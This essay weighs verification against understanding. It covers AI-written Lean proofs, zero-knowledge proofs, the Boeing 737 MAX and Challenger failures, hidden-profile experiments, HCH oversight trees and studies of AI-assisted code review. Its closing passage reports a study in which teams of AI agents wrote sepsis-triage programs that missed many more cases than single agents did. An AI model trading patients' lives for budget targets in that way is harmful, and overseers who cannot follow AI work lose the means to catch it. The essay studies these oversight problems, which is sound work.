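Long before AI, mathematicians relied on proofs that no one person had checked. One example is the proof of the theorem that classifies the finite simple groups. A group is a collection of operations that you can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. The theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. Roughly a hundred specialists wrote the proof over several decades, and it fills about 15,000 pages.

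Daniel Gorenstein announced in the early 1980s that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but one part relied on an unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with two volumes of about 1,200 pages. In the meantime, other mathematicians had used the theorem freely. Some specialists have spent years on a shorter version, partly because they fear that nobody will be able to follow the original once they are gone.

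In October 2026, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version, 17 million lines of Lean that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had written in 24 days. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, the company reports that the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. So the specialists were right about the theorem, but their division of labour had let mistakes through, as the 20 code reviewers' did. Their proof did have one advantage over the Lean version, in that each part had an author who could explain it, at least when it was new.

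People can also understand some AI proofs quickly. In early November 2026, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. Suppose a computer has to answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits, and we count how many bits it reads. The theorem implies that, for most strings, a quantum computer can't answer with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

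The conjecture is that if a low-degree polynomial always takes values between 0 and 1, and those values vary a fair amount, then at least one variable substantially influences them. The chance that a quantum computer answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind. An ordinary computer can therefore read the most influential bit, then the most influential of the rest, and continue until the remaining bits hardly affect the answer. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean had accepted the proof and that human experts had gone through and understood it.

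A readable proof may also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had studied it closely for months, and it had looked good so far. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it with the help of AI models. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rested on one step equivalent to the hypothesis.

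Conrad presumably understood much of Masullo's draft, more than anyone yet understood of Alpöge's proof, but that did not make the draft correct. Although understanding helps people find errors, it is a far less reliable check than Lean over 940 pages.

### Convinced, with nothing learned

Debate lets a judge reach a verdict after seeing very little of the argument. In cryptography, zero-knowledge proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, reveal even less. They convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

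Suppose a friend claims to have coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. The map has 50 borders. You want to check the claim, but your friend wants to keep the colouring secret. So your friend swaps the colours at random, perhaps turning red into blue, blue into green and green into red. Your friend then colours a fresh copy of the map in private and covers every country. You point to a border, and your friend uncovers the two countries it separates. If their colours differ, you play another round with a new random swap.

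If your friend is lying, at least one border has the same colour on both sides, so you have at least a 1 in 50 chance of catching the lie in each round. The chance that you miss the lie in all 684 rounds is at most (49/50)<sup>684</sup>, which is just under one in a million.

In each round you see only two different colours chosen at random, which you could have made up yourself. For the game to be "zero knowledge" as cryptographers define it, a program that doesn't know the secret must be able to produce fake records of the game that nobody can feasibly tell from real ones, however you choose your borders. The program guesses which border you will pick, gives its two sides different colours, and starts the round again if it guessed wrong. It needs 50 attempts per round on average.

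You end up convinced that three colours are enough, without knowing the colour of any country or how to colour the map. You can't convince anyone else by showing them a record of the game, because anybody could fake one. They must either trust you or play the game themselves. Later versions of the method can put the evidence in a file that convinces everyone who checks it, but they still won't understand why three colours are enough.

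Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed in 1986 that, if secure encryption is possible, any claim whose evidence a computer can check quickly has a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that the claim is true. One such claim is that the Riemann hypothesis has a Lean proof of at most 76,000 lines. In principle, Anthropic could have convinced the world of this without publishing any of the Lean proof. Mathematicians would still have learned that the proof exists, but they would have had no text to shorten, explain or extend.

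Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's "verifiability without transparency" has the same limitation as the game with the map, although it doesn't require anyone to hide an AI's reasons. If you have verified the AI's conference schedule and a speaker then cancels, you can check any new schedule the AI proposes, but you still don't know which sessions you could move yourself.

### Who needs to know why?

The view that correctness is enough is at its most convincing when people want to use a theorem as a tool. In 1976, Gary Miller found a fast test for prime numbers that never makes a mistake if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. Eric Bach later showed that, for a number n, the test has to try only the values up to 2(ln n)<sup>2</sup>, which is about 106,000 for a number with 100 digits. Alpöge's proof covers the version of the hypothesis that this requires, so Miller's test is now certain to be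 right. A programmer who uses it gains nothing more from knowing why the hypothesis is true. (The practical benefit is small, because mathematicians have had another fast and certain test since 2002.)

The philosopher John Hardwig defended this kind of reliance in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment or vouched for every part of it. Hardwig concluded that it is often rational to believe something because experts do, and that if you insisted on seeing all the evidence yourself, you would have fewer and worse beliefs. He later stressed that this requires trusting the experts' competence and honesty.

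Nobody has to trust Alpöge or Claude in this way about the Riemann hypothesis, because the checkers would have rejected a false proof from either of them. In that respect the proof is more secure than Hardwig's physics paper. But each of the 99 physicists could answer for some part of the work. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics objects that nobody can reasonably claim to understand Alpöge's proof or to be responsible for it. It also says that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct. The Lean community's later certification answers the second objection but not the first.

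The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede hold that a proof should be intelligible and that mathematicians should be able to share it. On this view, Alpöge's files establish a theorem but don't yet do all that a proof should. Anyone can download them, and a trained person could follow any single line, so being intelligible must require more than that. Presumably mathematicians should be able to see how the main steps lead to the result and explain this to colleagues, who can then judge it for themselves. Naskręcki's three steps partly meet this standard.

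The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann problem, takes a similar position in *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). Two weeks after the announcement, it wrote that the journey to "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous, and that the principles behind its prize rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

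Terence Tao had argued that summer, in a lecture McBurnett quotes, *Mathematics in the age of AI*, that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first to prove a result and more on "proof digestion". By this he means explaining, refereeing and publishing proofs and finding better ones. He considers finding better proofs, which gives a result "its right proof rather than its first proof", the most valuable part. AI may help with this work too, though Tao calls its record at explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed" because it tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones.

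All these people could agree that the Riemann hypothesis is true. They disagree about what mathematicians wanted from a proof, and here the history supports Tao and the Clay Institute. Computers had already confirmed the hypothesis for more than ten trillion zeros, and most number theorists believed it long before November 2026. They hoped to learn something new about the primes from a proof, and they will have to learn it from the 76,000 lines or from a better proof.

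### Stating what "safe" means

A programmer can use a theorem without understanding its proof, and an overseer may hope to use a verified AI system the same way. This works well for some properties of programs. The developers of the 40,000-line program could state precisely that it never deletes a customer's records at the request of a visitor who isn't logged in. A computer-checked proof of that statement would rule out the flaw that the 20 reviewers missed, even if nobody understood the program.

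The same program might let one logged-in customer delete another's records, and the proof would still be valid because nobody had mentioned this in the statement. A zero-knowledge proof would be worse, because the developers would be just as certain of the statement but couldn't read the program to look for what they had left out.

Mathematicians had 167 years to agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, and experts vetted its formal version without having to understand any proof of it. There is no agreed formal statement of "this AI system is safe". To write one, people would have to define serious harm precisely and describe the world in which the system will act, including how other people will respond to it. They could prove something narrower, for example that the system never sends a particular command, but it might do the same damage with a different one. A checker can save people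 from having to read the proof, but to choose a good statement to prove, they still need to understand the system and its surroundings well enough to know what could go wrong.

Overseers can check an AI's proof the way the Lean community checked Claude's. The community took the statement from its own library, compared it with what Claude had proved, and kept Claude's code away from the checkers, so it didn't have to trust Claude. An AI company could follow the same rules when an AI submits a program with a proof, and require that people write the statement before the AI starts work.

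A verdict on an AI system can also go out of date. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would stay valid, but a proof that an AI system is safe may no longer apply after a developer updates the model or connects it to new tools. Somebody who understood why the system was safe could often tell whether the change mattered. Without that person, the developer would have to verify the system again, and might not notice that the original statement no longer covers the main danger.

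Mathematicians can wait to understand a proof. Torres reports that Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas in Alpöge's proof, and a theorem does no harm in the meantime. A developer who has to decide this spring whether to release a model doesn't have years, and if the verdict was wrong, the model may do damage while people are still working out why it passed.

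## Why have organisations missed dangers that their members knew about?

Aviation regulators also work to deadlines. They must decide whether a new aircraft is safe before it carries passengers, and they rely on documents that nobody reads in full. This usually works very well. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) puts the recent worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. JATR, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, was a team of experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign authorities that met because the process had failed for the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017, and by March 2019 two had crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

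People at Boeing noticed several weaknesses in the 737 MAX years before those weaknesses contributed to its first crash. Engineers had also warned about the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

### A small movement of the tail

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher up. In one steep, high-speed test turn, the control column became easier to pull when it should have resisted smoothly. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor near the nose showed that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail, to push the nose down.

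At first MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, and it could act again after a pilot had corrected it. On both flights that crashed, a sensor wrongly showed a steep angle. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the first flight and four times on the second.

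Boeing assumed that a pilot would react to such a fault within four seconds. MCAS moves the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, so it would move little more than one degree in that time, which a pilot could easily correct. If the pilot took ten seconds, it would move the full 2.5 degrees. JATR found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind the four-second figure. The guidance was for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. Airline pilots don't, and a faulty sensor also sets off other alarms that distract them.

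### Who knew what

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, uses internal emails and interviews to reconstruct who knew about these weaknesses. Some facts never reached the people who needed them. In a simulator in 2012, one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Six internal documents repeated this finding between 2015 and 2018. At least four Boeing employees authorised to do certification work for the FAA had prepared, approved or received these documents, but Boeing could find no record that anyone had sent the documents to the FAA.

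There were gaps within Boeing as well as between Boeing and its regulator. The chief engineer of the 737 MAX project approved MCAS without knowing about the ten-second result, the reliance on a single sensor or the repeated activation. On the morning that Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version, a Boeing pilot asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the flight crew's manual, and the FAA official who agreed didn't know about the change.

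Other facts reached people who dismissed them. In December 2015, an engineer asked whether the failure of one sensor could set off MCAS. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to adjust the stabiliser, engineers asked about faulty sensors and safety. One colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down if its sensor was faulty. Another wrote that a pilot might fight MCAS and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, but didn't consider this a safety issue. Participants at a meeting that month decided that MCAS needed no redesign to deal with a faulty sensor. Boeing later told the committee that its experts had expected pilots to manage with familiar techniques.

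The FAA was somewhere between these cases. Boeing says it repeatedly told regulators about MCAS, by name and as a new system, and that FAA staff saw the expanded version during test flights. JATR accepts that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but found that fragments of the information had gone to groups that weren't in contact with one another. It believes that if FAA specialists had known the details, they would probably have demanded a separate analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the controls pilots use to raise the nose.

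Few people at the FAA could have put the fragments together. The office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while about 1,500 people worked in the Boeing organisation that certified aircraft on the FAA's behalf. By November 2016, the FAA had handed 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. In the last months before approval, it also handed over the two safety analyses that covered MCAS, which it had kept until then.

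### The worst case and the likely case

JATR's central finding is that nobody evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" in the documents Boeing submitted. MCAS was described across several documents, many of them revisions of papers written for the previous 737. Boeing's safety analysis covered a version of the software with only the high-speed settings. Boeing didn't update the analysis when it added the low-speed settings, because it considered high speed the critical case.

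Another analysis shows how a sensible way of dividing up a problem can hide a danger. When Boeing's engineers considered failures of the angle sensors, they examined the worst case, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives false readings, and correctly classed it as catastrophic. Since nothing could be worse, they didn't examine lesser failures, and they saw no need to repeat the analysis after adding MCAS. But MCAS had made a single false reading dangerous, and single failures are far more common. Suppose each sensor fails on one flight in 100,000, independently of the other. Both would then fail on one flight in ten billion, an acceptable risk for an airline, but at least one would fail on about one flight in 50,000.

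This resembles the missing permission check in the program with 20 reviewers. The sensor, the software and the pilot's response each looked acceptable given what people assumed about the other two. JATR observed that certification focuses on many small details, which may leave little opportunity to consider the whole.

Organisations can miss dangers even when they follow the rules. According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, government auditors concluded that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, even though Boeing and the agency had followed the established processes.

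### Cold O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Its booster rockets were built in segments, and pairs of rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed the joints between the segments. Cold rubber is slow to spring into a gap. The launch morning was unusually cold, and hot gas burned through a joint in the right-hand booster.

The presidential commission on the Challenger accident, chaired by William Rogers, traced the warnings up the chain of command in its 1986 report. Engineers first found an O-ring seal damaged by hot gas in 1981, after the second shuttle flight. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, warned a vice-president that the seals could cause a loss of life. That summer, a NASA manager formally restricted launches because of the O-rings, then waived the restriction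 for one flight after another. The senior officials who cleared Challenger for launch did not know about the restriction or the waivers.

On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings would be at least 53°F, their temperature on the coldest previous flight. NASA's booster managers objected strongly. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and recommended launching. The NASA managers didn't report the dispute to the officials who had the final say. The commission concluded that those officials would probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts.

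Thiokol and NASA engineers had briefed officials at NASA headquarters on the O-ring problem in August 1985, and the commission judged that briefing detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. So NASA's top officials knew about the general danger but discounted it, and they did not know that engineers had objected to this particular launch.

The strongest evidence against launching was the link between cold and O-ring damage, which nobody had pieced together. The discussion that evening concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings. One had been at 53°F and another at 75°F, so temperature seemed to make little difference. Once the commission added the flights without damage, the records showed O-ring damage on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest flights would all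 be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300. NASA and Thiokol had these records and could have seen the pattern by charting every flight.

### Secrecy without secrets

After years of studying the same evidence, the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed much of the failure to "structural secrecy" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She used the term for the way an organisation's structure keeps people from knowing things even when nobody is trying to hide them. She disagreed with the common view that managers had knowingly broken rules to keep to the schedule.

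Several ordinary features of NASA led it to miss dangers that its members knew about. Specialists understood little of one another's work. Before each launch, engineers presented their findings to a series of reviews, and the presentations got shorter at each level. Senior officials received far more documents than they could read, so they relied on summaries and signatures. Safety staff had to get their information from the people they were supposed to check.

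Vaughan also describes how engineers and managers came to accept O-ring damage. The joint was supposed to keep hot gas from reaching the rings. When a shuttle came back safely with a damaged ring, they worked out why the damage had been limited and classed it as an acceptable risk. The next flight with similar damage then looked normal. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance".

People pass on what they think matters, so a danger that one level discounts will often be missing at the next. Officials who saw "acceptable risk" on a chart got the engineers' conclusion without the doubts behind it. At Boeing's meeting in June 2016, the members decided that repeated activation was no worse than a single one, so they had no reason to put it in the certification documents and left it out. OpenAI's book summaries lost important clues because each level kept only what seemed important at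 the time.

Vaughan's explanation fits Boeing less well in one respect, because at least some people at Boeing had a reason to want their regulator to pay less attention. In 2013, Boeing employees noted that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact", and they agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an older system. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure says it is hard to know whether Boeing's later omissions were deliberate deception or poor judgement.

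### Choosing a student president

Experiments can remove such motives. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. In one version, each member read three facts that nobody else in the group had: two good points about candidate A and one bad point about candidate B. Everyone read the other facts about A and B.

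| | A: good points | A: bad points | B: good points | B: bad points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each member reads | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| The group has in total | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Psychologists call it a hidden profile when facts are divided among a group so that option B looks clearly better to each member, but option A looks clearly better to anyone who has all the facts. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, members were free to talk and only had to tell one another what they had read. When every member had read everything, 83% of groups chose A, but only 18% did when the facts were divided, averaged over two ways of dividing them.

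One reason is that a group is more likely to discuss a fact when more of its members know it. Suppose each of four members independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one member knows has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all four know has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>). The discussion therefore mostly repeats what everyone already knows, which confirms the impression they started with.

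A 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more of the shared facts than of the unshared ones, by about two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups that mentioned a larger share of their unshared facts made better decisions. Whether they talked face to face or through computers made no difference.

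Sharing all the facts isn't always enough for people to choose well. Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave people part of the information, let them form a preference and then showed them everything. Even without a group to withhold facts, most people failed to switch to the best option, because they gave more weight to facts that supported their first choice. So in laboratory experiments, facts can go unmentioned in discussion or be discounted by the individuals who see them.

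These experiments exaggerate the problem in one way, because the researchers arrange the facts so that every partial view misleads. Partial views are probably less misleading in most real decisions. But the students shared a goal and had nothing to gain from hiding what they knew, so politics or fear of a manager is unlikely to explain the result.

### The whole deck in mind

Some organisations do much better. Serious accidents are rare on aircraft carriers, even though crews launch and land jets within minutes of each other on a short, crowded deck, often at night and with many inexperienced sailors. The organisational researchers Karl Weick and Karlene Roberts tried to explain this in a 1993 paper on what they called "heedful interrelating".

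In Weick and Roberts's account, a good crew member does their own job while keeping in mind how everyone's jobs fit together, and adjusts what they do to suit. Someone who moves an aircraft, for example, thinks about where the next one will need to go. Each person has only a rough picture of the whole and corrects it by watching and listening. Weick and Roberts call this pattern a "collective mind". They argue that errors increase when people start to do their own jobs in isolation, even if they do them competently.

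Earlier research on carriers by Roberts, Gene Rochlin and Todd La Porte described some of the practices that support this. Crews talk constantly and repeat important settings aloud, so several people can notice a mistake. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck has the authority and the duty to stop flight operations at once on seeing a danger.

The evidence comes from watching crews closely, without a controlled comparison, so it can't show how much each practice contributes. Ludwig would also deny that the crew has a mind of its own, but the contrast with Boeing and NASA is useful even without that claim. Sailors can see the deck, while most of the people who certified MCAS saw documents about parts of it. Thiokol's engineers had to persuade several managers that launching was unsafe, but a sailor who has a doubt can stop the work. A crew also repeats the same operations thousands of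 times and learns quickly from small mistakes, as the navigators on the *Palau* did.

NASA had some feedback too, because O-rings came back damaged from earlier flights, but it took each safe return as reassurance. People who certify a new aircraft have even less to learn from, because they judge a design once and may wait years for the result. An AI company that reviews a new model is in much the same position.

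### What a bank knows

Courts sometimes have to decide what an organisation knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, and the bank had failed to report 31 withdrawals by one customer. Each time, the customer had given a teller several cheques that were each for less than $10,000 but together came to more. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew in their work, so if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank knew all three parts.

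The appeals court approved this instruction and upheld the conviction. It reasoned that companies divide knowledge among their employees and shouldn't be able to avoid responsibility by doing so. Lawyers call this the collective knowledge doctrine. It gives companies a reason to bring scattered facts together, since a court may treat a company as if it had already done so.

The objection to this doctrine is that adding up employees' knowledge may attribute a guilty state of mind to a company in which everyone is innocent. If one clerk knows the rule and another sees the withdrawal, neither has knowingly done anything wrong. In 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government combine employees' knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims. The lawyers Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in 1997 that even the Bank of New England case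 gives the doctrine little support, because there was evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. The appeals court in that case did require such evidence to show that the bank had broken the law wilfully, and didn't just add up its employees' intentions.

The doctrine resembles the logicians' distributed knowledge, but it is weaker because it adds up the facts that employees know without adding everything that follows from them. Under the judge's instruction, the company employing the 20 code reviewers would know what each of them knew about parts 4 and 15, but not necessarily that the two parts together left a flaw. The doctrine is best read as a rule about who should be held liable when nobody makes the connection, and it doesn't show that the company understood anything.

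### HCH as a bureaucracy

An HCH tree looks a lot like a large government department, with questions going down and short answers coming up. Some AI safety researchers think this resemblance alone is a reason to expect the tree to fail, and that anyone who has worked in a big organisation would see why.

Defenders reply that organisations fail largely because their members want different things. In standard economic models, people exaggerate their contributions and hide their mistakes, and much of the waste disappears if everyone has the same interests, as the copies in an HCH tree would. Boeing's history gives this reply some support. The employees who certified the aircraft on the FAA's behalf worked for Boeing, which wanted it approved, and JATR found signs that they were under undue pressure.

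But shared goals would remove only one cause of failure. The students in the hidden-profile experiments wanted the same thing and still chose the wrong candidate, and if Vaughan is right, most people at NASA were trying to launch safely. The critics similarly argue that a company of about 20 people who get on well and believe in the product still struggles to coordinate.

The critics think the main shortage is of good ways to divide problems, because a division works only if people can do one part while knowing little about the others. An engineer designing an instrument may find that the best way to fix a problem with the laser is to change the software, or that the customer never needed the feature that caused the problem. Ten people can design such an instrument if they keep explaining their work to one another until their knowledge overlaps, but a hundred people with a tenth of the time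 each would not have time to do this. Ought's relay players, who had ten minutes each, had the same difficulty.

The critics add that some work can't be delegated. If you can't tell a real expert from a confident fraud, you probably can't tell which assistants could, so asking assistants to find an expert doesn't solve the problem. Assistants also can't reliably correct a question that fails to express what you want. A business owner who works with a lawyer on a contract often gets a worse result than an owner who also knows the law, even though the owner and the lawyer are both doing their best.

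The other main reply is that an HCH tree could be far larger than any human organisation. Even if each person asked only two subquestions, its hundredth level would have about 10<sup>30</sup> people. The tree could devote 99% of its effort to checking, for example by giving the same question to many separate teams, having others criticise their answers and letting anyone ask what an instruction meant. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing could have used more engineers, and JATR recommended a review of whether it had enough.

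Adding more teams helps less when the question is wrong. Boeing's engineers asked for the worst way the sensors could fail and got a correct answer, which a thousand more teams would have confirmed. Some of those teams might have asked about single failures instead, but somebody would then have had to recognise that their answer was the one that mattered. One critic points out that we can't discover such gaps by watching a pipeline at work, because its output looks complete if we don't know what it overlooked.

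Size may also create a new problem, because some members of a huge tree will produce arguments that are wrong but very persuasive, such as an urgent warning that supposedly must reach the person at the top. Everyone who receives one may believe it and pass it on. In a larger tree, more of these arguments compete, so the ones that reach the top are more persuasive. Defenders answer that careful members would watch for this, but critics doubt that ordinary people would do so reliably.

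A less obvious difference between AI systems and people seems more promising, which is that a developer can train one model in an elaborate way of working and then copy it, whereas an organisation has to train its staff one at a time. Every copy could list what its part of the work assumes about the other parts, keep each objection attached to the answer it concerns and stop the process if it found a conflict. A carrier crew needs months of practice to acquire habits like these. Some of the critics accept this argument, though they want to see it tested. However, copies of one model also share its blind spots, and agents may still leave a problem for one another to deal with.

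Another advantage AI reviewers have over the FAA's engineers is that one model can read more material in the time available. In a hidden-profile experiment, the simplest remedy is to give one person all the facts, and most groups with full information find the best candidate. No FAA engineer had time to read everything about MCAS, but a current AI model could read the documents that described it in minutes and look for a single failure that affects the sensor, the software and the pilot together. That would not work if there were more material than any one model could read, and a model can discount what it reads, as people do. If it did find the danger, the engineers would still have to recognise that its warning mattered more than the many others they received.

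## Do people who review AI work with AI help still understand it?

Many software teams already let an AI read the material and tell a person what matters in it. Suppose the company that owns the 40,000-line program wants customers to be able to merge two accounts. One AI writes 900 lines of code for this. A second AI reads the code, asks for two corrections, and tells a person in a 100-word summary that the change merges accounts, passes all the tests, and has no security problems. The person reads the summary and clicks "approve". Reading the summary takes 24 seconds at 250 words a minute, while reading the code would have taken at least 36 minutes.

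The verdict may well be correct, and the second AI could probably answer new questions about the code, such as what happens if one of the accounts has an unpaid bill. The person could ask about this, but nothing in the summary would prompt them to. They may understand very little of the change without realising it.

### Looking where the AI points

Studies of AI-assisted review usually measure how long people take and how many defects they find. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2025), Rosalia Tufano, Alberto Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 29 experts review programs, sometimes starting from an AI-written review. The reviewers agreed with most of the AI's criticisms and concentrated on the code it had flagged instead of searching the rest. With the AI's help, they reported more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they neither saved time nor felt more confident.

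That AI was much weaker than current ones, so reviewers today would start from a better list of problems. But if they still look mainly where the AI points, they are unlikely to find what it missed. The study didn't test how well reviewers understood the programs, so it can't show whether the AI's help reduced their understanding.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin did test comprehension in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), though in people writing code rather than reviewing it. They gave 52 mostly junior engineers two short tasks using a Python library the engineers didn't know. Half could use an AI assistant, and they finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. They then averaged 50% on a quiz taken without AI, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors, which is what a reviewer has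 to do.

Engineers who left the coding to the assistant averaged less than 40% on the quiz. Those who asked it about concepts, or had it explain the code it wrote, averaged at least 65%. Each group was small, and the engineers chose how to work, so those who asked for explanations might have done better anyway. An experienced reviewer who already knows the library might also lose less understanding. But all these engineers worked with the code, while the person who approves the merged accounts sees only a summary.

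People may also learn less deeply from summaries. In experiments that Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun published in 2025, people learned about a topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, from either an AI's summary or ordinary web links, and then wrote advice for someone else. The summary readers wrote sparser and less original advice, even when both groups had seen the same main facts. Melumad and Yun think this is because people learn more deeply when they have to find and combine the information themselves.

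Asking the AI to explain its work doesn't necessarily protect a reviewer from accepting its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of fact-checking in which AI explanations made people more efficient but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers. An explanation may also fail to describe how the AI reached its answer. Zhang and colleagues also cite more encouraging studies. AI-written critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, and training an AI to convince a weaker checker made its solutions easier for people in a hurry to check.

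### Borrowed understanding

A reviewer who knows that they don't understand something can ask for more time or help. But in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people often think they understand things better than they do. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as a zip or a lock. People then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how the device works and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, and they fell further after people tried to answer a difficult question about the device. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. They found much less of it when they asked about facts, such as the capitals of countries, or the plots of films. Someone who approves a code change may therefore judge correctly whether they remember the summary, but overestimate how well they understand what the code does.

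In 2021, Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated a well-known study in which people explained how political policies would work. Across three experiments with more than 1,000 people, participants again rated their understanding lower after trying to explain a policy. The original study had also reported that explaining made people's political views less extreme, but Crawford and Ruscio didn't find this.

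People also seem to feel that they understand something better when they think others understand it. In 2016, Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about made-up discoveries, such as a rock that glows. Some read that scientists had fully explained the rock and others that scientists couldn't yet explain it, but nobody read an explanation. People rated their own understanding higher if they thought the scientists understood the rock. The effect disappeared when the story said the scientists' explanation was secret, so it probably depended on people feeling they had access to the explanation.

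An AI reviewer gives people this kind of access because it has read every line of the change and will answer any question about it in seconds. If Sloman and Rabb's result applies here, the person who approves the merged accounts will feel that they understand the change partly because the AI does. Researchers could test this directly by telling some people that an AI can explain the glowing rock but no scientist can.

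The closest experiments with AI measure how well people judge their own performance. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2025), Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from a law-school entrance test. The participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. People who knew more about AI judged their scores less accurately. Also in 2025, the research group METR found that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The 19% figure is out of date because the tools have improved so much, but programmers may still misjudge how much AI helps them.

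In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett applied these ideas to science. They warn that scientists who rely on AI may think they understand more than they do. Scientists may also believe they are considering every hypothesis when they are considering only those AI tools can test, and they may treat an AI as neutral although it reflects its training data and the people who built it. The point about hypotheses is the most important for oversight, because a reviewer who has read an AI's thorough answers to 30 questions can easily forget that there might be others. Messeri and Crockett argue that these risks exist but did not run an experiment to test them. Scientists have also always relied on instruments and colleagues they don't fully understand.

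### Eight coders and a project manager

If the person who approves the work doesn't understand it, the pipeline depends on its AI agents to notice problems with the work as a whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of AI agents notice such problems as well as one agent working alone.

One of their tasks was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, sending one home cost $500, and any patient with sepsis who went home would die. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but nobody could do both. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The budget covers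 only 14 treatments, so even a perfect program that kept to it would miss half of the cases.

The agents therefore had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Either a single agent wrote the whole program, or a project manager split the work between eight coders who could not message one another. All the agents in a team were copies of the same Claude model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. In a group of 28 patients, that is 16 or 17 more deaths. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two.

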